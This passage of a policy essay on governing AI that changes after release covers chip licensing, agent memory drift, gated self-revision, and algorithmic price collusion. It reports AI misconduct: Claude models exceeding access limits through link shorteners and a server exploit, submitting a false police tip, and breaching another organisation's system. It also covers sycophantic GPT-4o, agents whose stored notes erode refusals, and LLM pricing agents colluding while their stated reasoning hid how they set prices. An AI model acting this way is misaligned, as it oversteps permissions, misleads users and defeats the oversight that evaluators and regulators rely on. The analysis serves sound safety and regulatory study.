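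Chips already sold have no such counter. Manufacturers might add a weaker version to some of them through a software update, but owners would have to install it. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and no old chips retired, unlicensed chips would still provide half the total after one year and an eighth after three. An eighth would be ample for retraining, though it would not matter much to the race to build the largest models.

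### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It is meant to reveal whether exported AI chips are where they should be, but it would not make the chips expire.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by making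 the audits unannounced.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association questioned whether the stricter options would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, apparently disagreed in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalls the company's representatives telling him that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing.

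Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they rent out its chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and provides records for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

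The software relies partly on communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a question and receives a correctly signed answer within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer. Its owner can make it seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key.

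Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to tell apart two warehouses in the same city. The main weakness is probably that a check needs a connection. A chip that doesn't respond may be in the wrong country, broken or unplugged, and an inspector would have to visit to find out which.

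Location checks would work much better combined with offline licences. If the authority renewed a chip's licence only after a successful check, a chip that stopped responding to checks would soon stop working, and nobody would need to determine why it had stopped responding. Owners of fully offline machines could have them inspected instead. Nothing in Nvidia's announcement or the accounts of the bill suggests that anyone has adopted this combination.

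Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer in China can rent one in Singapore over the internet. Congress is addressing this separately through proposed licences for remote access.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House might vote that week.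 If the negotiated text keeps the one-year deadline, tracking need not begin until late 2027.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU has also considered who is legally responsible for documenting altered models. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that downloads and retrains a general-purpose model might also be a provider, but the Act does not make clear when.

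The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. This rule is separate from the one on substantial modification of high-risk systems.

A common approximation for the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

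6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. To reach that threshold, a modifier would need to run 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example at full speed for about 24 days. A firm that retrained the model on eight such chips for a day would use about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a three-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission expected that few modifications would qualify at first.

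Many developers do not publish how much computing they used. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful class of models and a third of 10²³ for the rest. The model in the example is in the second class, so its threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²², which is about 63 times lower. A firm could therefore become a provider because the original developer did not publish its computing figure.

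There are decent arguments for the rule. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, and a small firm that adapts a model to handle its own invoices should not have to write as much documentation as an AI laboratory. The duties also consist largely of describing the training, so it makes sense to impose them on those who did a lot of it.

The rule is nearly useless for finding dangerous changes. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training, yet this was far more than most earlier safeguards could withstand. Somebody could remove every refusal from a powerful model and publish the result using far less than a third of the original training compute. But a company that used a lot of compute to improve a model's Finnish might become a provider.

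Successive modifiers could also each stay below the threshold. If five firms each added a fifth of the original model's training computing, the last version would have had twice as much training as the first. Some changes to the weights involve hardly any training, such as the direct edits that a model made to itself in the experiment by Fan and colleagues.

A better criterion would be how the altered model behaves. Rules could require anyone who distributes an altered model to rerun the original developer's published safety tests and disclose the results. If the model failed tests it used to pass, the distributor would take on a provider's duties. This would cost little when the tests are automatic. It would not catch people who publish anonymously, but the websites that host models for download are few and easy to find, and they could run the tests themselves. Neither approach would cover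 copies that people keep private.

Even that test would miss changes made outside the weights. A firm can give a downloaded model access to a bank account, a long memory and new instructions without using any training compute, so the one-third rule would never apply. These additions may change the model's behaviour more than any retraining would.

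## AI agents that revise their own memory and instructions

An AI agent with a frozen model can still change through stored notes, as the customer-service agent tested by Tablan and colleagues did. Such an agent may also write small programs to reuse, or edit its own standing instructions.

A frozen model π answers a request *x* with π(*x*). With a memory *M*, the same model answers with π(*x*, *M*(*x*)), where *M*(*x*) is the part of the memory that the software retrieves for that request. The memory grows with each task, so the model may answer the same request differently next month.

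### Experiments on misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested models that retrain themselves, which generally became less safe, and agents that change only their memory, tools or workflow.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own strategies added to the input, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

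A second experiment covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, recording which past actions had earned good feedback. Seven leading models then acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memory. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Because the researchers supplied the memories, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents form misleading ones on their own.

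The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. The agent remained safe until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. One simulation with ten requests per test is weak evidence about timing, but this agent would have passed an inspection at round 50.

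Tools that agents wrote for themselves posed a different risk. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in one where security mattered. Across eight models, agents did the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. The tool itself was faulty in 24% to 48% of these unsafe cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's software. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular programs, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of them.

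A harmless-looking change to workflow made a group of agents less likely to refuse harmful requests. Software optimised the agents for coding scores and arrived at a process that generates three answers and combines them into one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured detailed answers, which are usually more harmful when the request is harmful.

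Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

### What experiments in 2026 added

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether experience of only harmless tasks can make agents less safe. They gave seven models a memory of such tasks, without changing the models' weights, then sent them harmful requests. All seven became less safe on all three sets of tests. In the tests for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the harmful requests, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23%, up from 17%.

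Longer inputs can confuse a model regardless of their content, so the researchers replaced the notes in memory with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the requests and Claude 17%, almost the same as without a memory, so the effect came from the notes' content. The notes recorded how to complete tasks but rarely when to decline them. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

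Some of the decline in safety occurred because the agents became more competent. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes helped the agent produce its output in the required format. Those agents had previously seemed safe partly because they failed at the task.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful experience affects an agent's later work on harmless requests. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the same script again.

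The researchers ran 25 sequences of tasks that alternated between malicious and harmless requests. They then erased everything except the agent's saved skills and gave it three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of those tasks, compared with 1.5% when the earlier requests had all been harmless. This kind of failure should worry product regulators more than obedience to harmful requests, because it happens even when the user asks for something harmless.

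In one agent, a safeguard that checked skills when the agent saved and retrieved them reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, but it also reduced the share of final tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A less strict version allowed harm in 5.3% of tasks and kept completion at 52.0%, which seems a good tradeoff. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the figures may differ for other models.

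Memory can also make an agent safer. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent that learned about hazards from 60 practice episodes and improved steadily on 90 others. At first it turned off a tap before the cup was full, but it later learned to wait. Its memory was designed to record how and when to deal with hazards, whereas most agents' memories record how to finish the job.

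### A gate for changes to a credit agent

Self-revision can make an agent better or worse, so a natural precaution is to test each change before the agent uses it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates this for agents that help decide on loans. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent may revise only its harness, meaning its instructions, its rules for using tools, and the combination of checks it runs. A supervisor can read a change to the harness, ask what prompted it, and reverse it, which is hardly possible with a change to billions of weights.

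The simulation covers one check, which decides whether to flag an alert about a company's owner. At first, the correct rule is to flag certain kinds of alert, such as bad press or political connections, if the owner's stake is at least 25%. Then the financial supervisor reinterprets the rule, and the agent starts raising too many false alarms.

The agent can repair itself only by making edits from a fixed set. It may move the threshold by set amounts, or add or remove a kind of alert. If these edits repeatedly fail, it may replace the ownership check with another from a fixed library, such as one that multiplies stakes along a chain of companies. The old check, which looks at a single link, would flag somebody who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the borrower, but the new one would not, because their effective stake is 24%.

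Every proposed change then has to pass a gate, which runs the current and proposed versions on past cases. Suppose the aim is to reduce false alarms. Let *n* be the number of past cases that deserved clearance, *b* the number of false alarms the change removes, and *c* the number it adds. The improvement is *g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the gate requires

*g* − 1.96√*v* > 0, where *v* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*² − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*³

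The gate requires an improvement too large to put down to chance, and it allows no more than 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right to become wrong. Before any change takes effect, the gate records its decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

In one run, the agent first proposed to stop flagging formal designations, such as sanctions listings. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points with a lower bound of 5.5. But it also introduced errors in 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases that the current version got right. This was about 26 times the limit, so the gate rejected the proposal. After 21 rejections, the agent began trying replacements from the library. The fifth was the correct one. It reduced false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and introduced errors in only 0.31% of cases.

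Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposals. It rejected 5,640 for lack of a clear improvement and 1,665 for spoiling too many cases. None of the admitted changes increased errors on a reserved set of cases.

For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a weaker test, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of the 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the owners it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag fewer people. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds made a similar mistake.

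The contrast between the two tests is the study's most convincing result. It is less impressive that the gate admitted no harmful changes, because the reserved cases closely resembled those the gate used, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The simulation also used no language model. Instead, a program picked edits at random from the permitted list, and the library always contained the right answer. Even so, the gate rejected the exactly correct version 25 times, mostly in the hardest setting, where the agent recovered in only half the runs. Doubling the 0.5% tolerance solved that problem without admitting a harmful change.

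The gate that decides which updates an agent keeps must stay fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a test can record every update an agent makes and still miss drift if the criterion for selecting updates has changed. An agent that could edit its own gate might pass every test while getting steadily worse.

### Whether gated changes are "pre-determined"

The EU AI Act exempts a learning system's changes from reassessment if the provider determined and assessed them at the start. Akhtyamov argues that his design can meet this condition because the provider can describe the edit space, the library and the gate in its technical documentation before sale. No regulator has reviewed this argument.

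The argument that the agent's changes are pre-determined is persuasive for a system as small as the simulated one. Five kinds of alert give 32 combinations. With 20 possible thresholds and two ways to measure a stake, there are 1,280 possible versions of the agent, and a provider could test every one before sale.

A reinterpretation also changes the correct answers, so compliance staff have to write the new rule as a program and relabel the past cases. When the simulation kept the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. A provider cannot assess how well each version follows a rule that does not exist yet. It could plan for foreseeable kinds of reinterpretation, such as a higher threshold, and the exemption should probably cover those. A new kind of rule would be much harder to describe as pre-determined.

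The argument is weaker still if a language model writes the edits in free text. The number of possible versions is then practically unlimited, so the provider can fix only the tests in advance, and the exemption would depend on how well those tests cover the Act's requirements. Akhtyamov's gate does not test for discrimination, because the simulated data include no protected characteristics. That would be a serious omission in real lending. The log would help with the untraceable drift that worries Nannini and colleagues, because it would record the cause and test result of every change to the harness. It would not show when the supplier of a hosted model had changed the model itself.

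### How quickly a company can correct a hosted system

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

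The whole episode lasted about five days, whereas Waymo took eight weeks to correct how its cars behaved around school buses. The first repair was a change to instructions, so the sensitivity to text that lets agents drift also makes them quick to correct.

Speed mattered because the fault reached many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Tests before release had missed the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

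Rolling back an agent that revises itself to its old weights would not remove the notes, tools or instructions it saved while the faulty version was running. The company would also have to restore the agent's memory to an earlier date, and users would lose anything useful the agent had learned since.

### Claude's false tip to the police

OpenAI could act within days because staff were watching a new release closely and the fault was obvious to users. But a connected system can misbehave for months without anyone noticing.

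On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident.

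Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a sensible precaution for tests, but a customer who bought an agent to work on the web could not do the same.

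An earlier incident, in January 2026, was harder to find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access, but missed a separate batch. Anthropic did not disclose the case until after late July, at least six months after it happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a faulty configuration had connected the models to the internet, while their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

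Reading 481 million transcripts at one a minute, without stopping, would take a person more than 900 years, so software has to do most of the searching, and somebody has to tell it where to look. The first review failed at that stage. All of these incidents happened inside a company that specialises in AI safety and had the records, and none involved an agent that had revised itself. An ordinary business whose agent has slowly changed would probably take longer to notice.

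### Thresholds and audits when models learn in use

Laws that apply only to the most powerful models often identify them by how much computing power was used to train them. Wilf-Townsend gives the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. He argues that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities from their users, because there will then be "at least as many models as there are users".

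Audits before release have the same weakness. An audit might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, but the model could later gain abilities through work in a university laboratory. A user might also gradually weaken a safeguard, deliberately or by accident. Some commentators would rather regulate developers' general practices than individual models, but Wilf-Townsend expects that approach to become less effective too if important changes happen after release.

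He wrote mainly about learning that changes a model's weights, and he allowed that it might turn out to be little more than better memory. He also distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. The misevolution experiments suggest that memory alone can undermine part of an audit. Stored notes reduced one agent's refusals by 45 percentage points, so an audit of refusals may be out of date within weeks. The evidence that memory adds dangerous abilities is much weaker, so training compute remains a reasonable, if rough, guide to those abilities.

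### The cost of monitoring every copy

An alternative is to keep checking each user's copy. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that predicts how a system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimate of the risk. The mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions, and people must still define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. The monitor must also observe the system continually, so an offline agent would need one on the same device.

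Periodic tests would be simpler. Suppose 500 million people each have an agent with its own memory, and each test request costs a tenth of a cent. Testing every agent with 20 requests would cost $10 million a round and would almost certainly detect a drop in the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%. A drop to 97.4% would be much harder to detect. With 200 requests per agent, at $100 million a round, a test could catch about three-quarters of the affected agents, but it would also wrongly flag about 3% of the unaffected ones, or more than 15 million.

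Standard tests would still miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. The coding agent that leaked settings files did so only when somebody asked for the standard scripts. To find a skill like that, an inspector would have to read what the agent has saved, which may include the user's medical questions, debts or business plans. Software on the user's own machine could read it instead and report only a score. This would be less intrusive, but a wrong score could still lead a human investigator to read somebody's private records.

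Wilf-Townsend also suggests that regulators might step in earlier, by controlling how developers allow their models to change. A gate like Akhtyamov's would fit this approach. It could run inside each copy of the agent, without a network connection or sending anyone the user's conversations. The developer would have to supply the test cases and put the gate where the agent cannot edit it. That is feasible for an agent on a company's servers or on a locked device, but anyone running an open-weight agent on their own computer could remove the gate.

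## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software that learns to keep prices high harms customers but earns money for the firm that runs it. The firm therefore has little reason to look for the fault or correct it, even if nobody there programmed or wanted the high prices. Oversight should otherwise be easy, because the software usually has a good connection and the firm can see every price it sets.

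### Why competition law usually needs an agreement

Competition law mostly punishes agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law similarly requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Two petrol station owners who agree on a price by phone break the law. But if each watches the other's sign and concludes that a price cut would only start a price war, both can legally keep charging the same high price, which economists call tacit collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that collusion without communication is not illegal under current US legal theory. Other rules cover firms acting alone, but generally only those that dominate their market.

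To break price-fixing law, firms must knowingly commit to a common plan, though they need not intend to hurt customers. When two pricing programs learn separately, there is no exchange of promises, and their owners may never have been in contact. Foreseeability matters in tort law, but it is not enough here, because a firm can foresee high prices without having agreed to anything.

The law tolerates tacit collusion partly because a court can order firms to stop communicating but can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Regulators have also assumed that people find it extremely difficult to collude without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is also true of software.

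### How two simulated sellers learned to collude

The simulated market has two firms, each with its own pricing program. In every period, the two programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices each. A unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. The price that maximises the firms' joint profit, as a monopolist would, is about 1.92.

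The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each possible price, it stores an estimate *Q* of the profit it can expect from then on, which makes 3,375 estimates. Suppose the program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns profit *π*, and finds itself in situation *s*′. It then updates one estimate:

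new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × (highest *Q* in *s*′)]

The learning rate *α* determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and *δ* determines how much the program values future profit. In the main experiment *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. By the millionth period it chooses at random less than 2% of the time. The rule contains nothing about cooperating with the rival or punishing it.

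Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 runs each. The average Δ was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

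High prices might have meant only that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other typically responded by cutting its price by 13%, to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases this punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, charged close to competitive prices. The programs with memory had apparently learned that undercutting is unprofitable because it is punished, and human cartels deter undercutting in the same way.

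### German petrol stations and other real markets

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu compared stations' margins before and after they appeared to adopt it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) gives the increases in the 2020 version of the study as 9% to 28%. The 9% is the average for stations with competitors, and the 28% is for markets with exactly two stations, both of which had adopted the software. Margins did not change if only one of the two had adopted it.

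Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also benefit a station without competitors. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits gradual learning. The increase is hard for customers to notice. If a station used to earn 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise adds just over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank.

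The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not know which stations used the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, and could have misclassified some stations. Random misclassification would normally make an effect look smaller, so it probably did not create this one. A station might also have bought the software because it already expected margins to rise. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on adoption across a whole brand, which depends less on conditions at any one station. The study cannot show what the programs had learned or whether they punished price cuts.

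Evidence from other markets is thinner. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* also cites Brown and MacKay's estimate that pricing algorithms raised prices by about 10% among large online retailers. It adds that existing data cannot show which features of the algorithms or markets cause such effects.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning is slow. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. The researchers reply that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them.

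Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer provide a stronger reply with experiments in which large language models set prices, following instructions in plain English. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these models avoid the long training that earlier pricing programs needed. In a market much like Calvano's, the models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, without being told to collude. Small differences in wording affected the prices, and models whose instructions stressed long-run profit charged more than models that were also reminded that lower prices sell more units. A shop owner could write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

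Some language models explain their reasoning before they choose a price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) conclude that monitoring these explanations is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion by itself. They tested nine models in markets with two and three firms. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. The model whose stated reasoning matched best still kept prices above the competitive level.

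Programs might also collude without copying each other's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which language models with lasting memory divided up markets by specialising in different products, without communicating. It also describes a study in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping assistants, leaving consumers worse off even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement.

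### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Critics doubt that firms use the algorithms that economists study. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing, and says that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. These are reasonable objections to treating an 85% profit gain as a forecast, but they weaken the general concern less, because researchers have since found high prices with quite different software. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs that estimate demand and then choose the most profitable price can arrive at high prices without threats or punishment.

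Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high by mistake. Suppose two shops' programs ignore each other's prices and happen to raise their own at about the same time. Each shop loses few customers, because the other has become more expensive too. Each program therefore underestimates how many customers a higher price drives away, and raises its price again. Customers pay more, but some economists would not call this collusion, because the programs do not enforce the higher prices.

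Simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical programs, whereas real firms have different models, private instructions and unequal information. Calvano and colleagues found that differences in cost reduced collusion only slightly, but a third firm that entered and left at random reduced the profit gain to less than 60%. When the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The programs then relearned, recovering most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

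The evidence shows that separate programs can learn to keep prices high, and the petrol study makes it likely that some have done so. The evidence does not show how common this is. The risk is probably highest in markets with a few stable sellers and visible prices, such as petrol stations in a small town.

### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market. But their results show that what a program learns is largely specific to its rival, so a test against an unfamiliar opponent might find a profit gain of 20% when the gain in the real market had been 85%. To avoid this, the authority would need every competing firm's program as it was when the prices were charged.

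Hartline and colleagues propose to test the prices instead. Their audit, which refines the method in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), measures a seller's regret, or how much more it would have earned with a different pricing rule if everything else, including its rivals' prices, had stayed the same. A competing seller should have low regret because it undercuts its rivals whenever that is profitable, while a colluding seller keeps passing up such opportunities.

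In a hypothetical example, a shop pays $10 a unit for its stock. On 50 days its rival charges $18 and the shop does the same. On another 50 days both charge $14. An auditor estimates what the shop would have sold at each price.

| Rival's price | Shop's price | Units sold a day | Daily profit at a cost of $10 | Daily profit at a cost of $13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $18 (actual) | 10 | $80 | $50 |
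| $18 | $16 | 16 | $96 | $48 |
| $18 | $14 | 18 | $72 | $18 |
| $14 | $18 | 2 | $16 | $10 |
| $14 | $16 | 4 | $24 | $12 |
| $14 | $14 (actual) | 15 | $60 | $15 |

The shop earned 50 × $80 + 50 × $60 = $7,000. A simple test compares this with what the shop would have earned by charging the best single price every day. That price was $14, which would have earned $6,600, so the shop passes. Hartline and colleagues use a stricter measure called calibrated regret, which compares the shop's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing each price it used with whichever price would have earned the most on those days. Charging $16 on the 50 days it charged $18 would have added $16 a day, or $800 in total. The shop's calibrated regret is therefore $8 a day averaged over the 100 days, and it would fail if the limit were $2 a day. The stricter measure is needed because a rival can manipulate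 some programs that pass the simple test into charging high prices, as Hartline and colleagues prove.

The audit suits adaptive systems because it needs a record of prices and sales but not the program, so it works even if the weights change every hour. It also does not require evidence of a message, a motive or a punishment. But the auditor has to estimate sales at prices the shop did not charge. The original method required the program to try every possible price occasionally. The 2025 version lets a seller avoid some prices, such as $3.00 when it prefers $2.99, but assumes the highest regret that the data allow.

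A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If the shop's stock had cost $13 a unit, its actual prices would have been the best available every day, as the last column shows, so its regret would be zero. A colluding seller could therefore pass by overstating its costs. Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers that charged high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a precise range for their costs, but had low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry.

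Honest sellers may also fail the audit. A new café might charge less than the most profitable price for a month to attract regular customers. An authority could clear it by ignoring regret from prices that were too low. It would be harder to clear a shop that kept its price high because it was saving limited stock for the weekend. The audit therefore seems better for choosing which firms to investigate than as automatic proof of wrongdoing, at least until authorities have tried it on real data.

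### Limits on what pricing software uses and how fast it responds

Regulators could instead restrict the design of pricing software. Hiding rivals' prices from a program would prevent it from punishing price cuts, but the two shops that ignored each other show that prices might rise anyway. Changing how programs learn may work better. *Learning to Charge More* reports that programs which update only the value of the price they charged can sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also estimate what other prices would have earned price competitively. A regulator would have to inspect the code to enforce a rule requiring these estimates, and firms often cannot make them accurately.

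Slowing the response to a price cut would weaken the threat that sustains collusion. Suppose a shop earns $100 a day at the high price. If it undercuts its rival, it earns $150 a day until the rival responds, and then $60 a day during a ten-day price war. If the rival responds after one day, the shop gains $50 and then loses $400. It breaks even if the response takes eight days. If the law let each shop change its prices only once a fortnight, the shop would gain $700 before the rival responded. The price war would also have to last at least a fortnight, but a war of that length would cost the shop only $560.

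A two-week delay would be impractical for petrol stations, whose wholesale costs change daily, and it would hold up price cuts. It would not prevent high prices that arise without punishment. But a limit on how quickly prices can change is easy to enforce, because anyone can check when a price changed.

Hartline and colleagues also describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a "pricing wrapper" to each program, so that the combination has low regret whatever the program learns. This is an embedded constraint much like the run-time monitors in aircraft. The wrapper needs the firm's true costs, and the firm has an incentive to overstate them.

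### What California's and New York's laws cover

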